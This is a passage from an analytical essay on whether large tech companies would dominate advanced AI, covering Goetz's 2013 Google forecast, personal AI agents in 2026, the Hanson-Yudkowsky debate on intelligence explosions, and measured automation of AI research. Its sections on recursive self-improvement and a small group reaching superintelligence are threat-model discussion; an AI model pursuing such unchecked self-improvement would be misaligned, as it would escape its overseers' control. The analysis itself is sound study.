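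5. It almost certainly had the largest research budget for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Anyone who received a billion dollars to start competing would still be 15 years and about $299 billion behind.
6. Its strategy since its founding had looked like an attempt to win.

Goetz argued that if superintelligence arrived around 2030, nobody would have time to catch up with Google before then. Goetz also predicted that Google would run the program on its own servers when they were least busy, so the singularity would begin between midnight and 5 a.m. Pacific time.

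In a second footnote, Goetz made the sixth point less demanding by arguing that Google need not intend to build superintelligence, because trying to dominate information search would look about the same. Goetz compared Page and Brin to chess players who keep making good moves until they find that they can checkmate the world. This argument addresses caution like Norvig's, since a company whose researchers care only about search and advertising could still end up in that position.

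LessWrong readers voted the post down to a score of −16. Goetz then added a section saying he did not really believe all of it, though he still thought Google was more likely to win than any other single contender. He said his main interest was how the size of the first successful project would affect the speed of self-improvement.

One commenter replied that the most likely winner may still be very unlikely to win. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, someone who holds ten while everyone else holds one has the best chance, but that chance is only 1%. The commenter asked Goetz for the probability that Google would start the singularity, assuming one happened before 2040. Goetz called the question a digression and declined to give a number, which left his forecast compatible with almost any outcome.

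Other commenters disputed the reasons. A programmer at Google doubted that its servers sat idle at night, and expected any AI team to have its own machines at all hours. Another reader recalled that IBM and then Microsoft had once seemed to have won. Goetz answered that neither company had collected the necessary data or ever acted as though it wanted to build AI. A third commenter argued that the algorithm was the hard part, that the Internet offered everyone practically unlimited data, and that Google hadn't existed 30 years earlier.

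Two commenters gave better reasons than Goetz did for picking Google. One pointed out that it had hired Geoffrey Hinton, a leading researcher on neural networks, programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units. The other thought Google was uniquely placed to build an AI that relied more on human knowledge than on its own problem-solving, and called such an AI "an automatic plagiarist of ideas", an unkind but recognisable description of an early language model.

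### The same assets on both paths

Goetz wrote about a machine that improves itself. He complained that Google had stayed out of biology and neuroscience, and that its plans therefore apparently didn't include humans. Less than two weeks later, Google announced Calico, a company that studies ageing. Page had described something closer to augmentation, a service that gives people exactly what they need to know. Both were talking about the same servers, researchers and data.

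Scanned books can train a program, as Dyson's host suggested, or let a reader search a great library from home. Search records can teach a machine what words mean and also help it give people better answers. In *Beyond Google and evil*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr took up Dyson's suggestion that users were becoming the "synapses" of a Google brain, so that person and machine formed one system, much like the networks of people and computers that Vinge had imagined. Taylor's story includes both paths, since StrongBot improves itself and then upgrades everybody else.

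This overlap distinguishes the claim that Google would be central from ordinary predictions about which company will win a market. But assets useful for almost anything are poor evidence of what their owner will do with them. Google could use all the assets on Goetz's list to sell advertisements, and it mostly used them for that.

### The purchase of DeepMind

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded to build general AI. Reports of the price ranged from $400 million to more than $500 million. The purchase supported Goertzel's prediction that Google would buy instead of build. *Ray Kurzweil Talks Google's Big Plans For Artificial Intelligence*, a post by Nerval's Lobster on the technology site Slashdot, discussed the purchase alongside Google's hiring of Kurzweil. It gave the familiar reason to take Google's AI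 effort seriously, which was that the company's data and infrastructure could supply what the scientists needed.

LessWrong readers mostly discussed whether Google understood the danger. One asked if anybody had had "a polite word" with the company about not killing everyone by accident. Others replied that Legg knew the arguments well and had discussed the risks in a 2011 interview on the site, and that Norvig's AI textbook covered them. DeepMind had also pushed for an ethics board to set rules for how Google could use its technology. A machine learning researcher told the news site Re/code that the board smacked of "self-aggrandizement", since AI was a long way from needing one.

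Another reader wanted Google to send its brightest people to talk full time for two weeks with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that studied the risks of superintelligence, and then report on whether the institute was right. Somebody objected that this was like asking the physicists at CERN to spend two weeks with an amateur who feared their particle collider would create a black hole. One reader hoped Google's purchase of DeepMind would slow dangerous work, because Google might put DeepMind's programmers on self-driving cars.

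The discussion showed that people at Google and DeepMind had heard the arguments, but not how much weight Google's managers would give those arguments when they conflicted with the company's business interests. DeepMind's later struggle for autonomy shows that this was in doubt.

### How the reasons held up

Goetz's forecast was for about 2030, so it is too early to know whether Google will build the first self-improving AI, but his reasons are easier to check.

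Google did have a computing advantage, though not quite the one he described. MacKenzie cites an estimate that Google may have been running a million machines in about two dozen data centres by 2011, most of them cheap general-purpose computers. Large language models instead run on accelerator chips, at first mainly the graphics chips that Nvidia designs for computer games. Goetz had written that graphics chips could change the picture completely within ten years, in which case Google "might take a sudden interest" in them. Google went further and designed its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, which it began using in 2015. Google could apply its experience with data centres to the new machines, but the number of older servers it had was no longer an advantage.

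Page was half right in guessing that AI would need computation more than clever algorithms. Today's models needed enormous amounts of computation, but they also needed an algorithm that could use it, and Google's staff supplied that too. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, a neural-network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another directly. Earlier designs had processed sentences largely one word at a time. The Transformer let developers split the work among many chips, which made giant language models practical.

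Google published the Transformer design, just as it had published its method for running programs across thousands of machines in 2004. One employee who read the Transformer paper told MacKenzie that it had seemed about as promising as several others. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher who had co-founded OpenAI, says he saw its importance the day after it came out. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which is what the T stands for. Google had an advantage in employing the best collection of researchers, but their ideas were as hard to keep inside the company as Xerox's had been.

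Data turned out to be less exclusive than Goetz assumed. Developers train language models mainly on text from the Internet, which OpenAI could collect as well as Google could. Page's premise that almost everything is on the Web should have suggested this. Google's records of what users click on improve its search results and help explain why rivals found it hard to compete in search, but OpenAI built a leading language model without them. The scanned books were useful, but other developers could partly replace them.

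The argument about money was the weakest. Goetz's $299 billion was Google's market value, which is the value of its shares, not a sum it could spend on AI. OpenAI came close to being his hypothetical challenger. It started in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, of which it received only part, and seven years later it had the world's best-known AI product. Goetz had compared Google with a newcomer working alone, and hadn't considered that another giant might fund the newcomer, as Microsoft did. The commenter who mentioned the lottery was also more right than anyone could have known, because the eventual front-runner didn't exist in 2013.

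Goetz's comparison with chess failed at the decisive moment, the release of a chatbot to the public. Google's researchers had built a Transformer-based chatbot, Meena, later renamed LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they couldn't get permission to release it. MacKenzie thinks this was partly because Google feared embarrassment. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day, after Twitter users taught it to post racist messages. The other likely reason was Google's existing business. Niki Parmar, one of the Transformer's inventors, said the company "wanted to optimise for the existing products". Search advertising brought in nearly $200 billion of Alphabet's $350 billion revenue in 2024, and a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens that income. Arrow had described the same conflict for a monopolist considering a new invention.

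In 2013, Goetz assumed that a company trying to dominate search would make the same moves as one trying to build superintelligence. For several years, however, protecting search gave Google a reason to hold back the technology that Page had once called the ultimate version of Google. The company made an all-out effort to launch a chatbot, Bard, only after ChatGPT succeeded, and 80,000 employees helped test it.

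## If AI strengthens human abilities, why would a large company matter?

OpenAI needed little more than a website to bring ChatGPT to the public. An assistant that manages its user's affairs also needs access to that person's mail, documents and accounts, and a few large companies already hold much of that material. Those companies played little part in the early plans for such assistants, and one of the first people to propose this kind of assistant imagined something closer to a library.

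### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but each experimenter had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours making the results comparable, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also found that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. Licklider was the only subject and admitted that this was a poor sample.

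In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that a person and a computer work on a problem together, with the computer doing the clerical work while the person was still thinking. At the time, a user might spend a day with a programmer and wait a week for a long printout. The person would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, while the machine would retrieve information and test the hypotheses against data. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever, because he thought machines might eventually outdo people at most kinds of thinking. He drew on an Air Force study group's estimate to suggest that people would have about 15 years to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

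Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), set out a broader programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He treated a person's tools, concepts and working methods as a single system, with the computer as the most promising new tool. He tied a pencil to a brick to show that slower writing would change how a person works, and perhaps thinks. The same reasoning explains why people are slow to change tools, since replacing one part of the system means relearning the habits built around it.

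Public money paid for much of this work. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and SRI funded Engelbart's two-year study. In 1962 Licklider began running computing research at the Advanced Research Projects Agency, part of the US Defense Department, and used its budget to support interactive computing at universities and in Engelbart's laboratory. Companies contributed too, including Bell, whose laboratories worked on speech recognition. But Licklider doubted that business needed a partnership between people and computers. He thought a company president would take it up only as a hobby, since business decisions usually left time for briefings.

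Licklider did see a reason for large scale. A fast computer cost too much for one person, so many people would have to share it. He imagined a network of "thinking centers", each combining a library with a computer, whose users would split the cost. Today's cloud services work much the same way, except that private companies own most of the centers.

### Why an assistant may favour an established company

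An assistant saves the most time when it already has the information a task requires. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) advertises an agent that connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets "with zero setup required". A rival can ask the user for permission to read the same Gmail account, but the user then has to trust a second company, and Google sets the terms on which outsiders connect.

Established companies also control the places where people first see a new assistant. A phone maker can put its own assistant on the home screen, and a company that sells office software can put one beside the document. Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark* contrasts Spark with OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. The writer guesses that ordinary users would not want to set up OpenClaw and give it access to their calendars, but would happily let Spark arrange a meeting. The search business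 gives this guess some support, since Google paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default.

An AI assistant improves with use. Its developer can learn from users' corrections, which helps the company with the most users. The assistant can also remember each user's preferences, which helps whichever company the user chose first, however small. Someone who switches has to reconnect every account, restate their preferences and put up with mistakes the old assistant had stopped making.

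### How a better rival can fail

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person's current assistant is worth $200 a year to them after paying for it, and a rival's would be worth $260. Switching takes ten hours, which the person values at $15 an hour, so it has a one-time cost of $150. The rival is worth $60 a year more, but someone who looks only one year ahead would lose $90 by switching, so they stay.

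A more patient person would move, because the extra $60 a year repays the cost after two and a half years. But that person has to believe the rival will stay ahead that long, which is a lot to assume when new models appear every few months.

Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another service in a usable form, can make switching assistants faster. If the old assistant has to export its record of a person's preferences and past tasks, moving might take two hours instead of ten.

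| | Without portability | With portability |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's extra benefit each year | $60 | $60 |
| One-time cost of moving | $150 | $30 |
| Result after one year | $90 loss | $30 gain |
| Time needed to recover the cost | 2.5 years | 6 months |

The rival could instead pay people to switch. Without portability, it would have to offer each user a little over $90, or about $9 billion for 100 million users. A company the size of Google or Meta could afford that, but few startups could. Switching costs therefore protect an established company better from small rivals than from other large companies.

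Portability alone would not require a phone maker to give an outside assistant the same access to the phone as its own assistant. That takes interoperability, meaning that different companies' products can work together. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a speech to a European Parliament event, calls for both and warns that AI will otherwise concentrate around a few incumbents.

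### Zuckerberg's case for personal superintelligence

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has made its own argument for augmentation. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, predicted that everyone would have a superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps them pursue their own goals. People would use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which can see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to unnamed others in the industry, that superintelligence should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work. Humanity would then live "on a dole of its output". Zuckerberg objected that prosperity and science have always advanced through individuals following their own aspirations.

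Zuckerberg's follow-up of August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, also argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everybody, because people's values conflict. He wants many agents, each working for its own user, to keep one another in check. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He also claims that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, so their success would favour institutions over individuals.

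The lawyer example works only if everyone's lawyer is about equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions, but people who want more compute will bid for it in an auction, and a corporation can outbid a tenant. Many of these AI lawyers would also run on Meta's machines. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that hides users' information even from Meta, and he is giving Meta's board the power to approve safety criteria for new models. These measures limit what Meta can learn and release, but users would still depend on Meta.

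Critics noted that Meta stands to gain from the argument. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed that open-source AI matters but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", although advertising brings Meta more than $59 billion a quarter.

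The contrast with other labs is also overstated. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, wrote about building a "personal super-assistant" in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. OpenAI has since described plans for a personal AGI that would help people with everyday tasks, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI outlines vision for a personal AI assistant for everyone*.

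Zuckerberg's plan for augmenting people includes self-improving AI. He wrote that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't give it substantial compute to do so will fall behind. He wants Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build enough compute to compete in self-improvement while still devoting the large majority of it to people's own goals. Small companies could not build on that scale, so his version of augmentation depends on large ones.

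### The personal agents of 2026

By October 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released or begun testing a personal agent, an assistant that keeps working between prompts and acts through its user's accounts.

Google announced Gemini Spark in May. It runs on Google's servers, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), it can search monthly card statements for hidden subscription fees, or turn meeting notes into a document and draft an email to go with it. Users choose which apps it can reach, and Google designed it to ask before it spends money or sends email.

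Microsoft aimed its agent, Autopilot, at companies. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Unveils New Copilot With Home, Code And Autopilot Features* (2026) reports that employees can give it a name and a role and tag it in Teams or Outlook as they would a colleague. Autopilot went into private preview at the end of September. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the wider Copilot product a "new OS for work".

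Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September for adults in the United States and Canada. Shopping soon became its most common use, with an average purchase of $200, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on sales that Muse arranges, and Zuckerberg expects the agent to earn more per user than Facebook and Instagram do. Such fees could tempt Meta to favour sellers that pay more, even when another seller would suit the user better.

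OpenAI and Anthropic had no office suite or social network to build on, so they relied on connections to other companies' products. OpenAI's dots, introduced on 29 September, connect to more than 4,000 apps. They work best when users grant broad access to their data and accounts, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. In October, Anthropic previewed Claude Duet for professionals and small-business owners. Duet connects to more than 6,000 apps, but Anthropic does not let it trade stocks or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent*. Existing customers have an easier start than new ones. Duet carries over the memory and connected apps from a person's Claude account, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

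These agents depart from Licklider's plan, in which people would ask the questions and the computer would have a "clearly secondary status" in recognising what was relevant. Duet sends its user a morning briefing on what needs attention, and OpenAI says dots may present finished work before the user thinks to ask for it. The company that designs such an agent therefore has some influence over what its users notice and work on, as well as how fast they work.

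### Could the market tip?

Max von Thun argued in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026) that personal agents could cause a market to tip, meaning that a lead brings in more customers until one firm or a few have nearly all of them. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly. He thinks models have become interchangeable for most tasks, so developers need another way to keep customers. He argues that an agent that knows a person well and acts through that person's bank and email accounts is much harder to leave than a chatbot.

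Von Thun points out that large companies tie their agents to products people already use. Gemini comes with Google's search engine and Android phones, Muse with Meta's messaging and social apps, and Copilot with Microsoft's office software. He adds that these companies restrict rivals' access to their platforms and buy possible challengers. A company whose agent stands between buyers and sellers could charge sellers unreasonable commissions, and the agent's user could not tell whose interests it served. He wants governments to stop companies from favouring their own agents, make switching easier, and require agents to act in their users' interests.

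Von Thun accepts that the market is still competitive, so his argument is a forecast. The early evidence fits it only loosely. Google reported that the Gemini app's monthly users rose from 400 million to more than 900 million in a year, as one would expect if bundling works. But Google also improved its models in that time, and the totals don't show how much of the growth came from bundling. Muse, which people had to choose to download, reached the top of the free-app charts in the United States and Canada.

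### Reasons to expect competition

ChatGPT is the best evidence against the incumbents' advantage. The user counts below come from the companies, except for Muse's, which comes from Meta's internal data as reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The counts cover different periods and dates, so they show the scale of each audience but can't be used to rank them.

| Assistant | Reported users | Date |
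|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 |
| Copilot apps | More than 100 million a month | July 2025 |
| ChatGPT | More than 800 million a week | October 2025 |
| Gemini app | More than 900 million a month | May 2026 |
| Muse | More than 3 million a week who send a prompt | Around 1 October 2026 |

Distribution helps to explain Meta AI's figure, since Meta put the assistant in apps that billions of people already used. But Microsoft had Windows and Office and attracted far fewer people than OpenAI. Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people had started using Muse by late October, which is a fast start but a tiny number compared with the chatbots' users. Most people have yet to choose a personal agent, so they have no stored context to lose.

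OpenAI does not seem to assume that it can do without hardware forever. It bought the device company of Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, and in January 2026 an OpenAI executive said the company was on track to unveil its first device later that year (Axios, *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, 2026).

People can also use more than one assistant and move a single task at a time, unlike the person in the worked example, who had to give up one assistant to get the other. Connections to outside services make this easier. ChatGPT can read and send iCloud mail and update the calendar on an iPhone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), although OpenAI makes neither iCloud nor the iPhone. Such connections last only as long as the other company allows access, and each additional agent with access to someone's mail is another security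 risk.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a way to separate an assistant from the company that owns it. In August 2026 Meta released one called Muse Glimmer that runs on a personal computer. A person who keeps files and the assistant's memory on that computer can replace the model without moving anything else. So far, though, closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to MIT and Georgia Tech researchers cited by Brookings, even though open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Someone also has to train an open model, and Muse Glimmer was trained by Meta, one of the largest technology companies.

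The large companies also limit one another. Soon after Muse appeared, a major online retailer blocked it from its site, citing privacy and security risks. Many people keep their work files with Microsoft and their personal mail with Google, carry an Apple phone and talk to their friends on WhatsApp. Each of those companies can make an outside agent less useful, but none has everything a complete assistant would need. Augmentation therefore gives large companies as a group an advantage over newcomers, but it is a much weaker reason to expect one of them to dominate.

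## If a small group builds a self-improving system, why would a large company matter?

Unlike a personal assistant, which needs access to its user's mail and calendar, a program that improves itself might need no users. In the simplest version of Good's intelligence explosion, a few researchers write such a program on ordinary computers, and a company with a million servers plays no part. Whether that could happen depends on what the process needs from outside, and people disagreed about this long before AI could do any research.

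### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how quickly a self-improving AI could advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky thought AI would differ from earlier technology because it could improve its own ability to make improvements. A scientist who finds a better way to think still has the same brain, but a program that finds one can rewrite itself, and the rewritten program does the next round of work. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, the process speeds up without outside help, and if it leads to fewer than one, the process dies out. A small group could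 win because it would only have to get a program past that threshold, and the program would then do most of the work.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that picks a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret, and emerges only when its costs are so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement that had substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

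The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart understood before almost anyone what computers would make possible. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked documents and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a vision, and those insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

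Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. He thought intelligence consists mostly of accumulated knowledge and skill, which he called content, and that a clever overall design contributes less. Developers who shared content and standards would then overtake anyone who worked alone. He also said that the best competitor's lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices and shrinks when information leaks. It also shrinks when firms need inputs from each other, because a supplier gains when its customer wins.

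Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not, since Engelbart's mouse made him quicker at his work without improving his brain. Yudkowsky said he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would behave differently. Anthropic is an odd case by that standard, because it is automating its own research and has also published a share prospectus.

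Language models learned from the writing of a vast number of people, which supports Hanson's view on content. But his argument is a stronger case against an isolated group than for a large company. The small insights could come from a community of universities, hobbyists and startups, and a newcomer can get a great deal of content for free from an open-weight model.

### A breakthrough on one graphics card

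In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a newer case for the small group that does not need recursive self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that can. He cites the human cortex as evidence that one exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units and, he argues, runs more or less a single learning algorithm. Its design has to fit in a rather small genome, and people have invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design.

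Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. That is a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He also guesses that once the new method did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of work in three years. *AI 2027*, a forecast he cites for comparison, puts the same progress at millions of person-years. He thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and knowing where the large data centres were would help governments only slightly.

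An obvious objection is that somebody would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The proof supports his view that an answer can stay hidden for a long time, but it also supports another objection he considers, that AI systems will find the new algorithm before people do. Byrnes replied that language models would be helpful research tools in the way that search engines are, which was easier to believe in 2025 than it is now.

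The cortex shows that a powerful learning algorithm can run on modest hardware, but not that people can find one without a long or expensive search. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains. The estimate of one graphics card also depends on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, which many researchers dispute. If he is right, though, failed experiments are cheap too, and a large company contributes little beyond a chip that anyone can buy.

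### Goetz on the size of the first project

In *I know when the singularity will occur*, Phil Goetz assumes that developers will switch on a human-level AI as soon as they have enough hardware to run it. The first one will therefore be about as capable as a person, whether it runs on a desktop computer or across all of Google's data centres. It can then become smarter by getting more hardware or by redesigning its algorithms. Redesign is harder, because the AI would have to be cleverer than the people who had just built it.

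A desktop AI that spread across the Internet might get a million times more computing power, which could let it become smart by brute force and then redesign itself. An AI that already filled Google's data centres would have less room to grow, since Goetz estimated that all the computers on Earth had at most about a hundred times as much power as those centres. He concluded that a large first project makes a sudden explosion in intelligence less likely. He also expected the first project to be large, as the moon landing and the sequencing of the human genome were. Nobody sequenced the genome alone, he wrote, although a very clever person could have done so in the 1990s by inventing cheap sequencing.

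A commenter who wrote software at Google thought the large AI was more dangerous. He or she argued that if a small human-level AI is possible, a machine with all of Google's servers and a team of its researchers should find the small design sooner than people working alone. Goetz answered that programmers routinely spread software over more machines, while a fundamentally more efficient algorithm appears perhaps once in ten years. He added that the large AI would start out no smarter than a person. He conceded that the intelligence explosion might come sooner, but thought somebody would have more warning.

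Events since then mostly support the commenter's view. Training a language model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company that can train a model can also run many copies. By September 2026 Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at the same time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). With that many agents, none has to be cleverer than its designers.

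Software also becomes more efficient much faster than Goetz assumed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's Claude models rewrite a small AI model's training code to make it run faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Faster code frees hardware just as a new learning algorithm would. Goetz's point about seizing hardware still holds, because a system that starts with a large share of the world's chips can't multiply its supply by taking the rest.

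### How much AI research is automated

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

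Most of the main ideas still came from people. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all their ideas for both models.

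By Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90% of it, Infobae reported. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's software, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI, which Anthropic thinks is also somewhat too high.

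In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so a group that could afford only small models might have overestimated what it had solved.

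METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

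### Why more AI labour may not be enough

Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code, but its models improve only about twice as fast. Both figures are rough, but the difference suggests that something besides writing code limits research. Suppose a researcher spends half of each day coding and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend all day on the other work, and useful output would only double. One reader discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that under these assumptions the amount of code should not more than double either. Anthropic's eightfold increase therefore suggests either that the proportions are flexible or that much of the extra code adds little. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the modelling.

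Compute is the limit that matters most for the role of large companies. Experiments use chips however quickly an agent wrote the code. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

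Here Y is research output, K is compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The number a sets how heavily compute counts, and r sets how well one input can replace the other. The usual way to express r is the elasticity of substitution, s = 1/(1 − r). When s is close to zero, extra compute adds little without extra labour, and vice versa. When s is large, one can easily replace the other.

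Suppose a = 0.5 and K = L = 1, so output starts at 1, and that compute then stays fixed while AI labour grows. If s is below 1, r is negative, so L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows. The expression in brackets falls towards 0.5, so output can never exceed 0.5^(1/r). This ceiling is 2 when s = 0.5 (r = −1) and 16 when s = 0.8 (r = −0.25). When s is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

| Elasticity s | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
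|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

These limits cap the speed of research, so a lab that reached them would keep making progress but would not speed up further. Better algorithms might raise the limits by letting the same chips run more experiments, unless researchers then need larger experiments.

In this function, a group with a hundredth of the compute also has a hundredth of the ceiling. AI labour needs chips too, so the group could run fewer agents. No lab could have unlimited labour on fixed compute, though assuming it helps show how the formula behaves.

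### Estimates of the elasticity

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate s in 2025, using data on the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model put s above 1, which would mean that AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of chips. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. Each experiment then takes more compute, so the number of experiments the labs could run had grown much less than their total compute. On that assumption, s came out below 1. The conclusion therefore depends on whether small experiments show what works in large models.

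In 2026 people argued about how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI and how much from chips. METR credited AI with about 80% of it. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and Tadepalli thinks the added compute deserves part of the credit. The calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37.

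Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, although Tadepalli says that the main result doesn't depend on the equation. Even with this fairly generous elasticity, a small group with the same labour as a large lab and a hundredth of its compute would progress at about an eighth of the speed. To match the lab's speed, it would need about 43 times as much labour.

Today's data isn't enough to settle the matter, partly because the differences are still small. With ten times the labour, the table gives 2.7 for an elasticity of 0.8 and 3.2 for an elasticity of 1, a difference well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. Labs also tend to add agents and chips together, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, when Codex use and the supply of compute were both rising. The best evidence is private. By Mowshowitz's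 account, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish explained that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap, so in Hanson's terms Anthropic was trying to stop an information leak.

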